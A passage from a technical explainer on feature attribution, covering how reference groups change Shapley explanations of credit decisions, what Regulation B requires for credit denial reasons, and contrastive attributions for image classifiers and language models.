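| 16.5% | 128 | −57 | +107 |
| 12.9% | 309 | −86 | +14 |
| 10.5% | 375 | −247 | +58 |
| All | 151 | +3 | +47 |

The quiet references presumably come mostly from the night and the busy ones from rush hour. Nine in the evening is a much better time for rentals than the night and a much worse one than rush hour, and the two effects nearly cancel.

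In the same case, a small sample of references gave imprecise attributions. The official KernelSHAP software warns users who supply more than 100 references. With 100 random references, the hour got −10, with a confidence interval from −36 to 15, and "working day" got +8, with an interval from −1 to 12. With the full test set, the intervals narrowed to 0.0–5.1 for the hour and 0.6–2.0 for "working day".

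Another model estimates whether an adult earns more than $50,000 a year. Merrick and Taly picked a person with an unusually high level of education but a very low score. Education has a mean attribution of −0.01 against the whole dataset. Its attribution is +0.08 against a cluster with 28% of the references, and −0.47 against a cluster that has 2% of the references and an average score of 0.67. A cluster with 55% of the references scores about as low as this person, and no feature's attribution against it exceeds 0.02 in either direction. Most of the comparisons behind the overall mean therefore do little to explain the low score.

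The remaining model predicts whether borrowers from Lending Club, an online lender, will default. It gave one high-income applicant a risk of 0.28, too high for approval. Asking why this risk was higher than that of applicants the model would accept gives a somewhat different attribution from asking why it was above average.

| References | Average risk | Credit score | Address | Income | Recently opened accounts | Debt-to-income ratio |
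|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Accepted applicants | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.03 |

Merrick and Taly conclude that the comparison with all applicants would mislead people into thinking that credit score, income and debt did not matter. Together these three features account for 0.07 of the 0.23 difference between this applicant and the accepted ones. The intervals extend less than 0.001 on either side, so chance does not explain the change. Still, recently opened accounts come first in both rows, so an applicant told only the main reason would hear the same one from either comparison. Each of the three studies explains a single prediction, and Merrick and Taly chose five clusters arbitrarily, so the studies show that a mean can mislead but not how often.

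### References close to the applicant

The Lending Club example compares every rejected applicant with the same group of accepted applicants. In *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations*, Albini, Long and colleagues (2021) object that such a group may have little in common with the applicant. A customer with a new account and no mortgage learns little from a comparison with homeowners who opened their accounts decades ago. They instead compare the applicant with counterfactuals, which are inputs close to the applicant's that the model accepts. In their experiments, these are the 100 nearest accepted cases in the training data.

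This choice resolves the earlier mismatch for the refused applicant (1,0), where the counterfactual explanation consisted of collateral alone but the attribution against (0,0) gave collateral 0. The only applicant who passes is (1,1). With (1,1) as the reference, income gets 0 and collateral gets −20, so the attribution now matches the counterfactual explanation in identifying only collateral.

A large value still does not tell the applicant which way to change a feature. Albini and colleagues add a "derived trend" for this purpose,

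$$\tau_i=\operatorname{sgn}\bigl(\mathbb{E}[x'_i]-x_i\bigr)$$

which is +1 if the counterfactuals have a higher average value of feature $i$ than the applicant, and −1 if they have a lower one.

They tested the method on two credit datasets and one on wine quality, using up to 4,000 rejected cases from each. A simulated user changed only the few features that counted most against them, in the suggested direction, until the decision flipped. They measured the size of the change as the total distance moved, in each feature's percentiles. On all three datasets, comparing with the nearest accepted cases led to a smaller change more often than a larger one, whether the alternative was the whole training set, all cases with the opposite label or all cases with the opposite prediction.

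Some of the method's advantage in this test could come from better trends rather than better references. Its attributions came with a trend computed for each applicant, while the alternatives had to use one general trend per feature, based on the feature's correlation with the outcome. The test also involved no real applicants.

A nearby accepted reference may differ from the applicant in ways that do not matter. *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations* (Albini, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a model that rejects an input if $x_1$ is 1 and either $x_2$ is 1 or both $x_3$ and $x_4$ are. The applicant has a 1 for every feature, and the accepted reference has a 0 for the first five. Counting changed features would give each of the five 1/5. The Shapley values of the yes-or-no decision are 7/12, 3/12, 1/12, 1/12 and 0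 for $x_1$ to $x_5$. The largest value goes to $x_1$, which every rejection requires, and $x_5$ gets nothing because the model ignores it.

An analyst could instead undo every change in the reference that isn't necessary for the new decision. The paper proves that the remaining changes then receive equal Shapley values for the decision, so the attribution adds no information to the list of changed features. The reduced reference may also no longer resemble a real person.

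### References chosen by the person asking

Watson (2022) argues in *Rational Shapley Values* that the right reference group depends on who is asking and why. That person specifies which outcomes to contrast with, which features to hold fixed and how the others may vary, while the Shapley formula stays the same. If several groups are possible, the best is the one whose attribution leads to the decision with the highest expected benefit for that person.

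One of Watson's examples is Ruth, a hypothetical homebuyer. A model trained on German credit data gives her a 0.73 probability of success, just below the 0.74 she needs for a loan. The average applicant gets 0.70. Attributions computed against all applicants therefore explain why she did slightly better than average, which doesn't help someone whose application has failed. Watson instead compares her with successful applicants who have similar demographic characteristics. Her job now contributes +0.128 to the log-odds, and the length of the loan contributes −0.115. The loan she wants is about twice as long as the group's average, so she could ask for a shorter one. Her age counts even more against her, at −0.168, but she can't change that.

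In another example, two diabetes patients, Bert and Ernie, have identical records, and the model predicts that their disease will progress quickly. Bert will not give up bread and pasta, and Ernie will not give up meat, so Watson chooses a different reference group for each. Bert's attribution is 95 for body mass index and 29 for blood pressure, which favours a low-fat diet. Ernie's is 43 for body mass index and 67 for blood pressure, which favours a low-carbohydrate diet. Both attributions are correct, but neither is evidence that the diet would work. Watson takes the effects of the diets from medical research and assumes that either change would be enough.

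The choice of reference group can also affect an audit. Watson built a model to imitate COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores the risk that US defendants will reoffend, and examined the 264 defendants with the highest scores. Watson compared them with the whole dataset, which is the standard reference, and with 356 defendants aged 33 or under who had at least one prior offence but scored in the lower half. The attribution values for race differed more between Black and white defendants with the second reference group. An auditor who used only the whole dataset would have found weaker evidence of bias in the imitation model.

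One objection is that people could keep trying reference groups until they get the explanation they want. Watson replies that the group they need may be empty, that a nearly empty one gives unstable results, and that everyone should state which group they used. As datasets grow, almost any group will contain enough people, so the first two safeguards weaken and disclosure becomes the main one.

### Irrelevant and impossible references

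Some references satisfy every formal requirement but make the attribution useless. IME draws all possible feature values with equal probability, so in the income example almost every reference has a capital gain, although over 90% of the people in the data have none. Capital gain then gets −0.79, and no other feature gets more than 0.04 in either direction. The attribution correctly explains why this person scores lower than a group of artificial examples, almost all with capital gains.

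A single artificial reference can be just as problematic. Researchers often use an all-black picture as a neutral reference for images, but Oliveira e Silva and colleagues point out that tabular data rarely has an equivalent, and that choosing zero, the mean or the median can fundamentally change the attribution. In physical simulations, zero may not be a permissible value. *OperatorSHAP* (2026), which applies Shapley values to neural networks for such simulations, recommends a mean value for quantities such as density and permeability.

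Even when two real people are compared, the Shapley formula can create impossible combinations of features, because it mixes values from both people. Suppose an applicant owes $900 on a card with a $1,000 limit (90% utilisation), and the reference person owes $500 on a card with a $5,000 limit (10% utilisation). One mixture combines the applicant's $900 balance with the reference person's $5,000 limit and 10% utilisation, although $900 is 18% of $5,000. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) avoids this by treating balance, limit and utilisation as one feature, so that all three change together. As a result, the three no longer have separate attributions.

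Watson thinks impossible mixtures of feature values, such as teenage grandmothers, are acceptable when an auditor only wants to know what the model has learned. They are a problem when the question is about the world the model describes. Analysts can try to exclude them by estimating dependencies between features or by training a classifier to filter out unrealistic inputs. *RelShap* (2026) warns that the estimates can introduce dependencies that do not exist, and that filtering depends on the quality of the classifier.

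### Reasons for a credit denial

In the United States, the choice of reference has legal significance. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must give specific reasons or tell the applicant of the right to ask for them. In its official commentary on Regulation B, which implements the Act, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) describes two ways to choose the reasons when a lender uses a credit score (*Comment for 1002.9*). The lender can pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of applicants "at or slightly above the minimum passing score", or below the average of all applicants. Any other method that gives substantially similar results to either is also acceptable.

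Recent changes do not seem to have affected this rule. According to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, the amendments that took effect in July 2026 concern disparate impact, the discouragement of applicants and special-purpose credit programmes. The bureau withdrew a circular on denials by complex algorithms in May 2025, according to CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*, but that was a separate document. Sudjianto and Burakov still cited both comparisons in October 2026.

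The two methods can give different reasons for the same denial. Suppose a scorecard adds up points for three factors and the pass mark is 60. An applicant scores 50.

| Factor | Applicant | Average just above the pass mark | Average of all applicants | Shortfall against near-passers | Shortfall against all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 20 | 22 | 34 | 2 | 14 |
| Use of available credit | 12 | 22 | 20 | 10 | 8 |
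| Length of credit history | 18 | 17 | 20 | −1 | 2 |
| Total | 50 | 61 | 74 | 11 | 24 |

The main reason is the applicant's use of available credit when the comparison is with applicants who barely passed, but payment history when it is with all applicants. People who barely pass have often missed payments too, so a poor payment record does little to distinguish this applicant from them. Because the scorecard is additive, each factor's shortfall is its Shapley value with the sign reversed.

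The applicant would probably respond to one reason by paying down a card and to the other by paying bills on time. Yet the commentary does not require the lender to say which group it used or how a factor counted against the applicant. It also advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help, so on a scorecard with a dozen factors, a reason listed under one method could be left out under the other. Comparing with all applicants works especially badly for someone like Ruth, who is above average but below the pass mark, because she might fall short of the average on very few factors or none.

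The commentary assumes that every factor has its own score, which is not true of a model with interactions. For such models, Nair and colleagues, who worked at the bank Wells Fargo, use Shapley values that compare the applicant with an accepted one. They report that lenders commonly use an applicant with maximum or near-maximum values as the reference, and suggest that the median would be more reasonable. In the scorecard above, comparison with a perfect applicant would make every factor look like a failing unless the real applicant had full marks for it.

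Even a lender that compares an applicant only with people near the pass mark can still choose which of those people to use. Sudjianto and Burakov simulated an applicant who had recently fallen seriously behind on a debt and was using 53% of the available credit. The missed payments contributed most to the gap in scores when the comparison was a broad sample of applicants who had narrowly passed. When they narrowed the sample to those with more similar payment problems, who used 27% of their credit on average, the applicant's use of credit contributed most.

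## Choosing the class to compare with

A credit model computes one score, so the analyst only has to choose which other applicants to compare with. A classifier computes a separate logit for every class, so the analyst also has to choose which class to compare with. Someone who asks why a model labelled a picture "wolf" may want to know why it did not label it "husky". To answer this, the analyst keeps the reference and attributes the margin $z_P-z_Q$, where $z_P$ is the logit of the fact ("wolf") and $z_Q$ is the logit of the foil ("husky").

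### Subtracting one attribution from another

Many methods need no new calculation for this. Write $\phi_i(f)$ for the attribution of feature $i$ when the method divides the output $f$, with the input and the reference held fixed. A method is linear in the output if $\phi_i(af+bg)=a\,\phi_i(f)+b\,\phi_i(g)$ for any two outputs and any two constants. With $a=1$ and $b=-1$,

$$\phi_i(z_P-z_Q)=\phi_i(z_P)-\phi_i(z_Q)$$

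Shapley values have this property because their formula is linear in $v$, which is also why they can be averaged over references. Integrated Gradients has it because the gradient of a difference is the difference of the gradients. LIME has it too if the analyst fits both linear models by least squares to the same altered inputs with the same weights.

Suppose an image classifier has a wolf logit and a husky logit, both 0 at the reference.

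| Output | Fur | Ears | Snow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf logit | 4 | 1 | 3 | 8 |
| Husky logit | 4 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| Wolf minus husky | 0 | −1 | 2 | 1 |

In an isolated reading of the first row, fur matters most. But fur adds just as much to the husky logit, so it cancels out in the contrast between wolf and husky. The ears favour husky, but the snow outweighs them, so the model predicts wolf. If the features contribute separately to each logit, removing the snow would leave 5 points for wolf and 6 for husky, and the label would change. Fur may well be why the model gave "bicycle" a low score, but the contrast with husky would hide that.

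Subtracting one class's attributions from another's requires the same reference input for both. If the references differ, the results no longer add up to a difference in margin between any two inputs.

Methods that discard signs are not linear in the output. Some image methods report the absolute value of each gradient. Grad-CAM, which weights the feature maps in a late layer of an image network by the gradients of a class logit, normally sets negative values to zero. Suppose a collar in the picture gets −2 for wolf and +2 for husky, so the contrast (wolf minus husky) should be −4. Subtracting absolute values gives 0, and subtracting clipped values gives −2. An analyst can avoid the error by keeping the signs until after the subtraction. In *Why Not Other Classes?*, Wang and Wang (2022) drop the clipping step from Grad-CAM so that negative regions can count as contrastive evidence.

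### A function added to every logit

The strongest argument for the contrast comes from the softmax, the formula that most classifiers use to turn logits into probabilities:

$$p_c=\frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_s e^{z_s}}$$

Adding the same function $g(x)$ of the input to every logit leaves the model's probabilities unchanged for every input, because the factor $e^{g(x)}$ appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator and cancels. But under a method that is linear in the output, each single-logit attribution changes from $\phi_i(z_P)$ to $\phi_i(z_P)+\phi_i(g)$, where $g$ can be any function. Attributions for the margin between two logits do not change, because $g$ cancels in the subtraction.

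For example, if $g$ contributes 10 points through the ears, the wolf row becomes 4, 11 and 3, and the husky row becomes 4, 12 and 1. Ears now have by far the largest value in both isolated readings. The bottom row is still 0, −1 and 2.

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, conclude that single logits and their gradients are "meaningless on their own". Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, altered VGG19, a widely used image network, by adding to every logit ten times the summed activations in the top left corner of the last pooling layer. The network's probabilities did not change, but its logit-based Grad-CAM maps highlighted the top left corner, whether the class was "soccer ball" or "maze". Maps based on probabilities stayed the same. Further training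 would not remove the addition, because the training loss depends only on the probabilities.

Nobody adds such a function to an ordinary network, and the logit gradients of ordinary networks do tend to highlight sensible parts of a picture. Srinivas and Fleuret propose that this happens because a logit also acts as a rough model of what pictures of its class look like. Gradient maps became more informative when they trained networks to strengthen this model, and less informative when they trained networks to weaken it. So a wolf-logit attribution may describe a typical wolf picture rather than what separates wolves from huskies. The argument shows that a model's predictions can't confirm a single-logit attribution, not that every such attribution is meaningless.

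The argument depends on the softmax, which gives the same probabilities when the same constant is added to every logit. It doesn't apply to a two-class model with a single logit, because that logit is already the log-odds of one class against the other, or to a model that scores each label independently, because changing any logit changes that label's probability.

The argument also does not determine which foil to use. The function $g$ cancels in every combination of logits whose weights sum to zero, and the margin is only one of these. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017), the paper on the DeepLIFT method, recommends subtracting a feature's mean contribution to all classes. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016), an earlier paper on the same method, pointed out that a feature with equal weight for every class effectively contributes nothing. By contrast,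 *Finer-CAM* (2025) uses gradients of $z_P-\gamma z_Q$, with an adjustable factor $\gamma$. Unless $\gamma$ is 1, a term $(1-\gamma)g$ remains.

### The contrast inside a probability

An analyst who attributes a probability instead of a logit is already making a contrast, even without naming a foil. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, work through the derivative. Raising the fact's own logit changes its probability at the rate $p_P(1-p_P)$, and raising the logit of another class $s$ changes it at the rate $-p_P\,p_s$. By the chain rule,

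$$\nabla p_P=p_P(1-p_P)\,\nabla z_P-p_P\sum_{s\neq P}p_s\,\nabla z_s$$

Taking out the common factor gives

$$\nabla p_P=p_P(1-p_P)\Bigl[\nabla z_P-\sum_{s\neq P}\alpha_s\,\nabla z_s\Bigr],\qquad \alpha_s=\frac{p_s}{1-p_P}$$

The weights $\alpha_s$ sum to 1, so the bracket is the gradient of the fact's logit minus a weighted average of the other logits' gradients, with each rival class weighted in proportion to its probability. Wang and Wang call this the weighted contrast. They compare it with a mean contrast, which weights all rivals equally, and a max contrast, which uses only the rival with the highest logit.

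Suppose the classifier also has a fox logit, to which fur contributes 3, ears 3 and snow 0. The totals of 8, 7 and 6 give probabilities of 0.67 for wolf, 0.24 for husky and 0.09 for fox. Husky has a weight of 0.73 and fox 0.27. If the logits are linear in the features, the attributions for wolf are as follows.

| Wolf compared with | Fur | Ears | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (logit alone) | 4 | 1 | 3 |
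| Husky (max contrast) | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| Husky and fox equally (mean contrast) | 0.5 | −1.5 | 2.5 |
| Husky and fox by probability (weighted contrast) | 0.27 | −1.27 | 2.27 |

Fur regains a little credit because it does help to rule out a fox.

The factor in front of the bracket becomes very small when the model is confident, falling from 0.22 when $p_P$ is 0.67 to 0.001 when $p_P$ is 0.999. It scales every value in a gradient map equally, so it doesn't change the ranking of features, but it makes the sizes of values hard to compare between pictures. One remedy is to attribute the log-odds, $\ln\frac{p_P}{1-p_P}$, whose gradient is exactly the bracket. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) uses log-odds for a similar reason when tracing a language model's outputs to its training examples.

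The equivalence holds for the gradient at a single input. The probabilities change along the path that Integrated Gradients follows, and so do the weights. Its attribution for a probability is therefore not, in general, a fixed weighted sum of its attributions for the logits.

### Testing the weighted contrast

Wang and Wang begin with a photograph of a seabird. A network gave it a probability of 0.22 for black-footed albatross and 0.73 for northern fulmar. They blurred the regions that Grad-CAM marked as evidence against albatross, which should have raised the albatross probability, but it fell to 0.01. When they instead used the weighted contrast to choose which regions to blur, the albatross probability rose to 0.84.

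In one of two larger tests, they then altered the pixels of 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection, by tiny amounts in the direction each attribution indicated. Across nine networks, changes based on the weighted contrast raised the target class's probability and the network's accuracy more than changes based on the logit gradient did. Raising the logit did not reliably raise the probability.

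The other test used five collections of similar-looking birds, aircraft, dishes, flowers and cars, and only pictures whose second most likely class had a probability above 0.1. For each of the top two classes, Wang and Wang kept either the regions that counted for the class or those that counted against it, and obscured the rest. They then measured that class's share of the two classes' combined probability. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge repeated the bird test in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"* (2025). The table gives both sets of results for Grad-CAM with blurring.

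| Class and regions kept | Share before | Logit | Weighted contrast | Logit, repeated | Weighted contrast, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely class, regions for it | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Most likely class, regions against it | 0.71 | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| Second class, regions for it | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.76 |
| Second class, regions against it | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

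In the bottom row, keeping only the parts of the picture that the logit map marked as evidence against the second class made that class more likely. The logit maps for the two classes tend to highlight the same bird, so neither shows what distinguishes one class from the other.

Eriksson and colleagues obscured equal numbers of pixels for both methods, which rules out the explanation that one method removed more of the picture. They also confirmed the main pattern of the pixel-changing test, but only after correcting an equation and learning from Wang and Wang that the changes had been three times as large as the paper stated. They could not reproduce the look of the heatmaps. Their versions had much larger negative areas.

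Their more basic doubt is about what the tests prove. The weighted contrast follows the gradient of the probability, and the tests score methods by changes in probability, so it is "very expected" that it outperforms the logit. They add that researchers had attributed probabilities before, and see the paper's value in explaining why this amounts to a contrast. The advantage also shrinks when one class dominates. For bird pictures whose second class had a probability below 0.1, keeping the regions in favour of the top class left its share at 0.98 with either method. A contrast with a named foil can still help in such cases, for example when the model is confidently wrong and the analyst wants to compare its answer with the correct one.

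Wang and Wang themselves found that logit attributions are better at locating the object, while probability attributions focus on differences between classes, so an analyst who only wants to know where the wolf is may reasonably choose the logit. The best output also seems to depend on the attribution method. Lerma and Lucas recommend logits for Grad-CAM, because of the vanishing factor, and probabilities for path-integration methods. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024), which tests whether methods can find triggers planted in a model, reports that Grad-CAM-type methods did better with probabilities and path methods with logits, almost the reverse of that recommendation.

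### Groups of easily confused classes

Weighting rivals by probability can produce an odd comparison when a picture contains several objects. *Two-Stage Holistic and Contrastive Explanation of Image Classification* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a network assigned a picture probabilities of 0.839 for cello, 0.081 for acoustic guitar, 0.036 for banjo, 0.021 for violin and 0.008 for electric guitar. The formula for $\alpha_s$ gives acoustic guitar about half the weight in the contrast for cello, and violin only 13%, even though violin is the real alternative to cello for the same instrument and the guitar labels refer to another instrument in the picture.

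Xie and colleagues therefore sort the classes into groups before explaining anything. They run the network on its training pictures, list the top labels for each, and cluster labels that often appear together. The groups reflect the network's confusions rather than a dictionary's categories, so screwdriver ends up near syringe. A first set of heatmaps contrasts each group with the other groups, which locates the object. A second set contrasts each class with the rest of its own group, inside the region already found:

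$$\hat H_c=\max(0,\;H_c-H_{\text{rest of group}})$$

The clipping comes after the subtraction, so it hides the evidence against a class but does not distort the evidence for it. In the example, the bottom of the instrument's body supports cello over violin, and the middle of the strings supports violin.

Xie and colleagues tested whether people could use these maps. They showed participants a picture, two easily confused labels and two heatmaps, and asked which heatmap belonged to which label. The participants were 60 postgraduates on a machine-learning course and 60 first-year students without such training. Each participant saw only one kind of map.

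| Kind of heatmap | Postgraduates correct | First-year students correct |
|---|---|---|
| Separate map for each class | 45% | 40% |
| Earlier one-stage contrast | 57% | 51% |
| Two-stage contrast | 83% | 75% |

Guessing would give about 50%, so the separate maps did not help. The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of using two stages, because the earlier method also combines the maps differently, multiplying one by the inverse of the other instead of subtracting. People could also match a map to a label even if the map misrepresented the model. Xie and colleagues tested for that separately by deleting the highlighted pixels from 10,000 ImageNet pictures. The network's preference for a class over its rivals disappeared faster with the two-stage maps than with the separate maps or either one-stage version.

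### A single direction in the last layer

In most neural classifiers, the last step is linear. The network turns the input into a list of numbers $h$, called its representation, and multiplies it by a list of weights $w_c$ for each class to get the logits. The margin is then

$$z_P-z_Q=u^\top h,\qquad u=w_P-w_Q$$

Any part of $h$ at right angles to $u$ adds the same amount to both logits. Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, discard that part by projecting the representation onto $u$:

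$$C(h)=\frac{u\,u^\top}{u^\top u}\,h$$

To find out how much a feature matters to the contrast, they mask words in the text, or remove a concept such as gender from $h$, and compare the model before and after. If $p$ stands for the probabilities before the change and $q$ for those after it, the measure is

$$\delta=\frac{p_P}{p_P+p_Q}-\frac{q_P}{q_P+q_Q}$$

Both fractions depend only on the margin, so the other classes do not affect them. Because the projection preserves the margin, $\delta$ reflects only the masking or removal of the concept.

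One of Jacovi and colleagues' models predicts which of 27 professions a person has from a short biography. In the data, 9% of paralegals are men, compared with 62% of attorneys. When they masked names and pronouns in the biographies that the model had assigned to paralegals, $\delta$ averaged 0.105 with attorney as the foil, 0.012 with accountant and 0.0002 with composer. An auditor who chose composer would have concluded that the model hardly uses names and pronouns. Removing gender from the representation had its largest effect on the paralegal and attorney pair, with a $\delta$ of 0.804, and the next largest was 0.225, for professor against teacher.

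Another model decides whether one sentence follows from a second, contradicts it, or does neither. Earlier research had found that such models rely on shared words when they answer "follows". Jacovi and colleagues found that this word overlap helps the model choose "follows" over "neither" ($\delta$ of 0.433) but hardly at all over "contradicts" (0.006). Their method removes only the information about a concept that a linear model could detect, so a small $\delta$ does not prove that earlier layers do not use the concept. The same choice of foil arises for language models that predict the next word, where every word in the vocabulary is a possible class.

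### Models without classes

Some models only compute a representation and have no classes to contrast. For these, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Corpus Attribution for Explaining Representations*, replace the fact and the foil with two sets of examples. The corpus $\mathcal C$ might contain pictures of dogs and the foil set $\mathcal F$ pictures of cats. The output to attribute is

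$$\gamma(x)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal C|}\sum_{c\in\mathcal C}s(x,c)-\frac{1}{|\mathcal F|}\sum_{v\in\mathcal F}s(x,v)$$

where $s$ is the cosine similarity of two representations, a measure of how closely they point in the same direction. Lin and colleagues prove that $\gamma$ depends on the input only through its position along one line, which runs from the average direction of the foil set to that of the corpus. This line plays the same part as $u$ does in a classifier.

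In one test, the researchers started from blurred X-rays, restored the pixels with the highest attributions first, and tracked the probability of the right diagnosis. With RISE, which hides random parts of a picture, the average probability during restoration was 0.84 for the full contrast, 0.70 for the corpus without a foil set, and 0.62 when they restored pixels at random. The full contrast did best in nearly all the combinations of method and dataset they tried. One exception was Integrated Gradients on small photographs, where a method without corpus or foil scored 0.40 and the full contrast scored 0.39.

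Captions can replace examples if a model represents text and pictures in the same space. With "This is a photo of a bee" as the corpus and "This is a photo of a flower" as the foil, the attribution highlighted the bee. The approach cannot explain a corpus that the model has learned nothing about. *DiffCAM* (2025) also contrasts a picture with a chosen group of examples, which may belong to the same class as the picture.

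### Contrastive concept importance

Heatmaps show where the evidence is but not what it consists of. In *Contrastive Concept Importance* (July 2026), Visser, Roberts and Hammer attribute the margin to visual concepts instead of pixels. They collect the activations in the next-to-last layer of a ResNet50 image network for pictures of one class. They then factorise the matrix of activations, $A$, to find ten directions, or concepts, whose non-negative combinations approximate it. The result is $A\approx UW^\top$, where $W$ contains the concept directions and the entries of $U$ give how strongly each concept is present in each picture.

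For a new picture with concept strengths $u=(u_1,\dots,u_{10})$, they rebuild the activations from the concepts and compute the margin between the target class $a$ and the foil class $b$:

$$\hat M_{a,b}(u)=z_a(uW^\top)-z_b(uW^\top)$$

Integrated Gradients divides this margin among the concepts. With a reference $u'$, the contrastive concept importance (CCI) of concept $i$ is

$$\mathrm{CCI}_i=(u_i-u'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial \hat M_{a,b}\bigl(u'+\alpha(u-u')\bigr)}{\partial u_i}\,d\alpha$$

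Visser and colleagues set $u'$ to zero, meaning no concept is present. If only a linear layer follows the concepts, the gradient is constant, and the CCI is the concept's strength times its per-unit effect on the margin. A positive CCI means the concept supports the target, and a negative one means it supports the foil. Earlier concept methods often used Sobol indices, which measure how much of an output's variation a concept accounts for. These are never negative, so they cannot show which class a concept favours.

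The main example is beagle against English foxhound, a pair the network often confuses. Beagle concept 9 is important for the beagle logit but matters much less to the contrast with foxhound. Concept 2 has a strongly negative CCI, so it moves the network towards foxhound, even though it comes from pictures of beagles and a reader of the ordinary importance scores would take it as evidence for a beagle.

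A CCI near zero can mean that a concept affects neither class or that it affects both equally. To distinguish the two cases, Visser and colleagues split each value:

$$\mathrm{CCI}_i=P_i+Q_i$$

$P_i$ is the concept's attribution for the target logit, and $Q_i$ is its attribution for the foil logit with the sign reversed. In the wolf example, $P_i$ and $Q_i$ are 4 and −4 for fur, 1 and −2 for ears, and 3 and −1 for snow. When the target is beagle and the foil is foxhound, several important concepts resemble fur, with large effects that partly cancel. When the foil is Rhodesian ridgeback, a breed the network less often mistakes for a beagle, more of the same concepts raise the beagle logit while barely raising or even lowering the foil logit.

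The split is less reliable than the total because $P_i$ and $Q_i$ are single-logit attributions. Adding the same function to every logit would raise one and lower the other by the same amount. Their sum and the model's predictions would stay the same, but a concept could go from one-sided to shared.

Visser and colleagues checked the rankings by deleting concepts and measuring the change in the margin. To delete a concept with direction $w$ from the activations $a(x)$, they subtract the part of the activations that lies along it:

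$$a(x)-\frac{\langle a(x),w\rangle}{\|w\|^2}\,w$$

They did this for 202 pairs of classes, removing two concepts at a time. The score, called lift, was the change in margin in the predicted direction, minus the change from deleting two concepts chosen at random or by their ordinary importance for the target class. Concepts chosen by CCI changed the margin more in the predicted direction than either random concepts or those chosen by ordinary importance. The advantage over ordinary importance was clearest when the aim was to find concepts that favour the foil, as one would expect, because ordinary importance is not designed to find such concepts. As with the weighted contrast, a test that measures the margin favours a ranking built from the margin. Visser and colleagues also warn against relying on the exact size of a CCI value, since the concepts only approximate the network's activations.

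A further test measured whether the top two concepts affect only the distinction between the chosen pair or also a broader one, such as dogs against everything else. For beagle and foxhound, deleting them changed the broader distinction too, which suggests that they partly represent what all dogs have in common. The effect was more specific to the pair when the foil was further from the target in ImageNet's category hierarchy, and the same tendency appeared across 12 target classes.

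All these results come from one network, and the concepts come from the target class alone. With a fixed set of concepts, exchanging target and foil only reverses the signs. But an analyst who asks why a picture shows a foxhound rather than a beagle would normally extract the concepts from foxhound pictures, and could get an explanation that uses quite different concepts than the reverse question would. Visser and colleagues suggest building one set of concepts for all classes.

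## Comparing one word with another in language models

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, so picking the next token is a classification with tens of thousands of classes. Someone who asks why the model wrote a particular verb might want to know why it wrote a verb at all, why it used that form of the verb, or why it wrote that verb rather than another that would also fit. An attribution for the verb's logit combines the answers to all three questions.

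*Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) gives an example using GPT-2, a model from 2019, which continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Ordinary attributions usually give the largest value to the word just before the prediction, here "from". This makes sense, because "from" calls for a word ending in "-ing", which rules out most of the vocabulary. But "crying" and "walking" also end in "-ing", so "from" doesn't explain why the model preferred "barking" to them. When "crying" was the foil, the word "barking" is compared with, the attribution highlighted "dog". When the foil was "walking", it highlighted "stop".

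As in any softmax classifier, the gradient of a probability contrasts the fact with a weighted average of all the foils, here the rest of the vocabulary. These foils differ from the fact in grammar, meaning and other ways, so using a probability instead of a logit does not separate the questions either. In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) used Integrated Gradients to attribute the logit, the log-probability and the probability of the same tokens in a model's answers to 120 factual questions. The resulting rankings of the prompt tokens had correlations of only 0.47 to 0.62 with each other.

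A language model's earlier output also becomes part of its input and can receive much of the attribution. In Nguyen's experiment, the tokens already generated received 29% of the total absolute attribution and the user's question 25%. Most of the rest went to formatting tokens. When a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir", the words "Le chien est" help to predict "noir" because an adjective is likely to follow them. A reader could wrongly conclude from their high values that the English sentence hardly mattered. Using "blanc" (white) as the foil would focus the attribution on the choice of colour.

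### Three contrastive methods

Yin and Neubig adapted three existing methods. Let $q_P$ and $q_Q$ be the model's outputs for the fact and the foil, and let $x_i$ be the embedding of input token $i$, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model. The contrastive gradient norm adds up the absolute values of the gradient:

$$S_i=\bigl\|\nabla_{x_i}(q_P-q_Q)\bigr\|_1$$

Contrastive gradient times input multiplies the gradient by the embedding instead, which preserves the sign:

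$$S_i=\nabla_{x_i}(q_P-q_Q)\cdot x_i$$

Contrastive erasure replaces the embedding with zeros and runs the model again. If $x_{\neg i}$ is the input without token $i$,

$$S_i=\bigl[q_P(x)-q_P(x_{\neg i})\bigr]-\bigl[q_Q(x)-q_Q(x_{\neg i})\bigr]$$

Leaving out $q_Q$ gives the ordinary version of each method. Gradient-times-input and erasure are linear in the output, so an analyst can also get the contrastive version by subtracting one word's ordinary attribution from the other's. The gradient norm is not linear. It shows how strongly a token affects the choice, but not which of the two words it favours.

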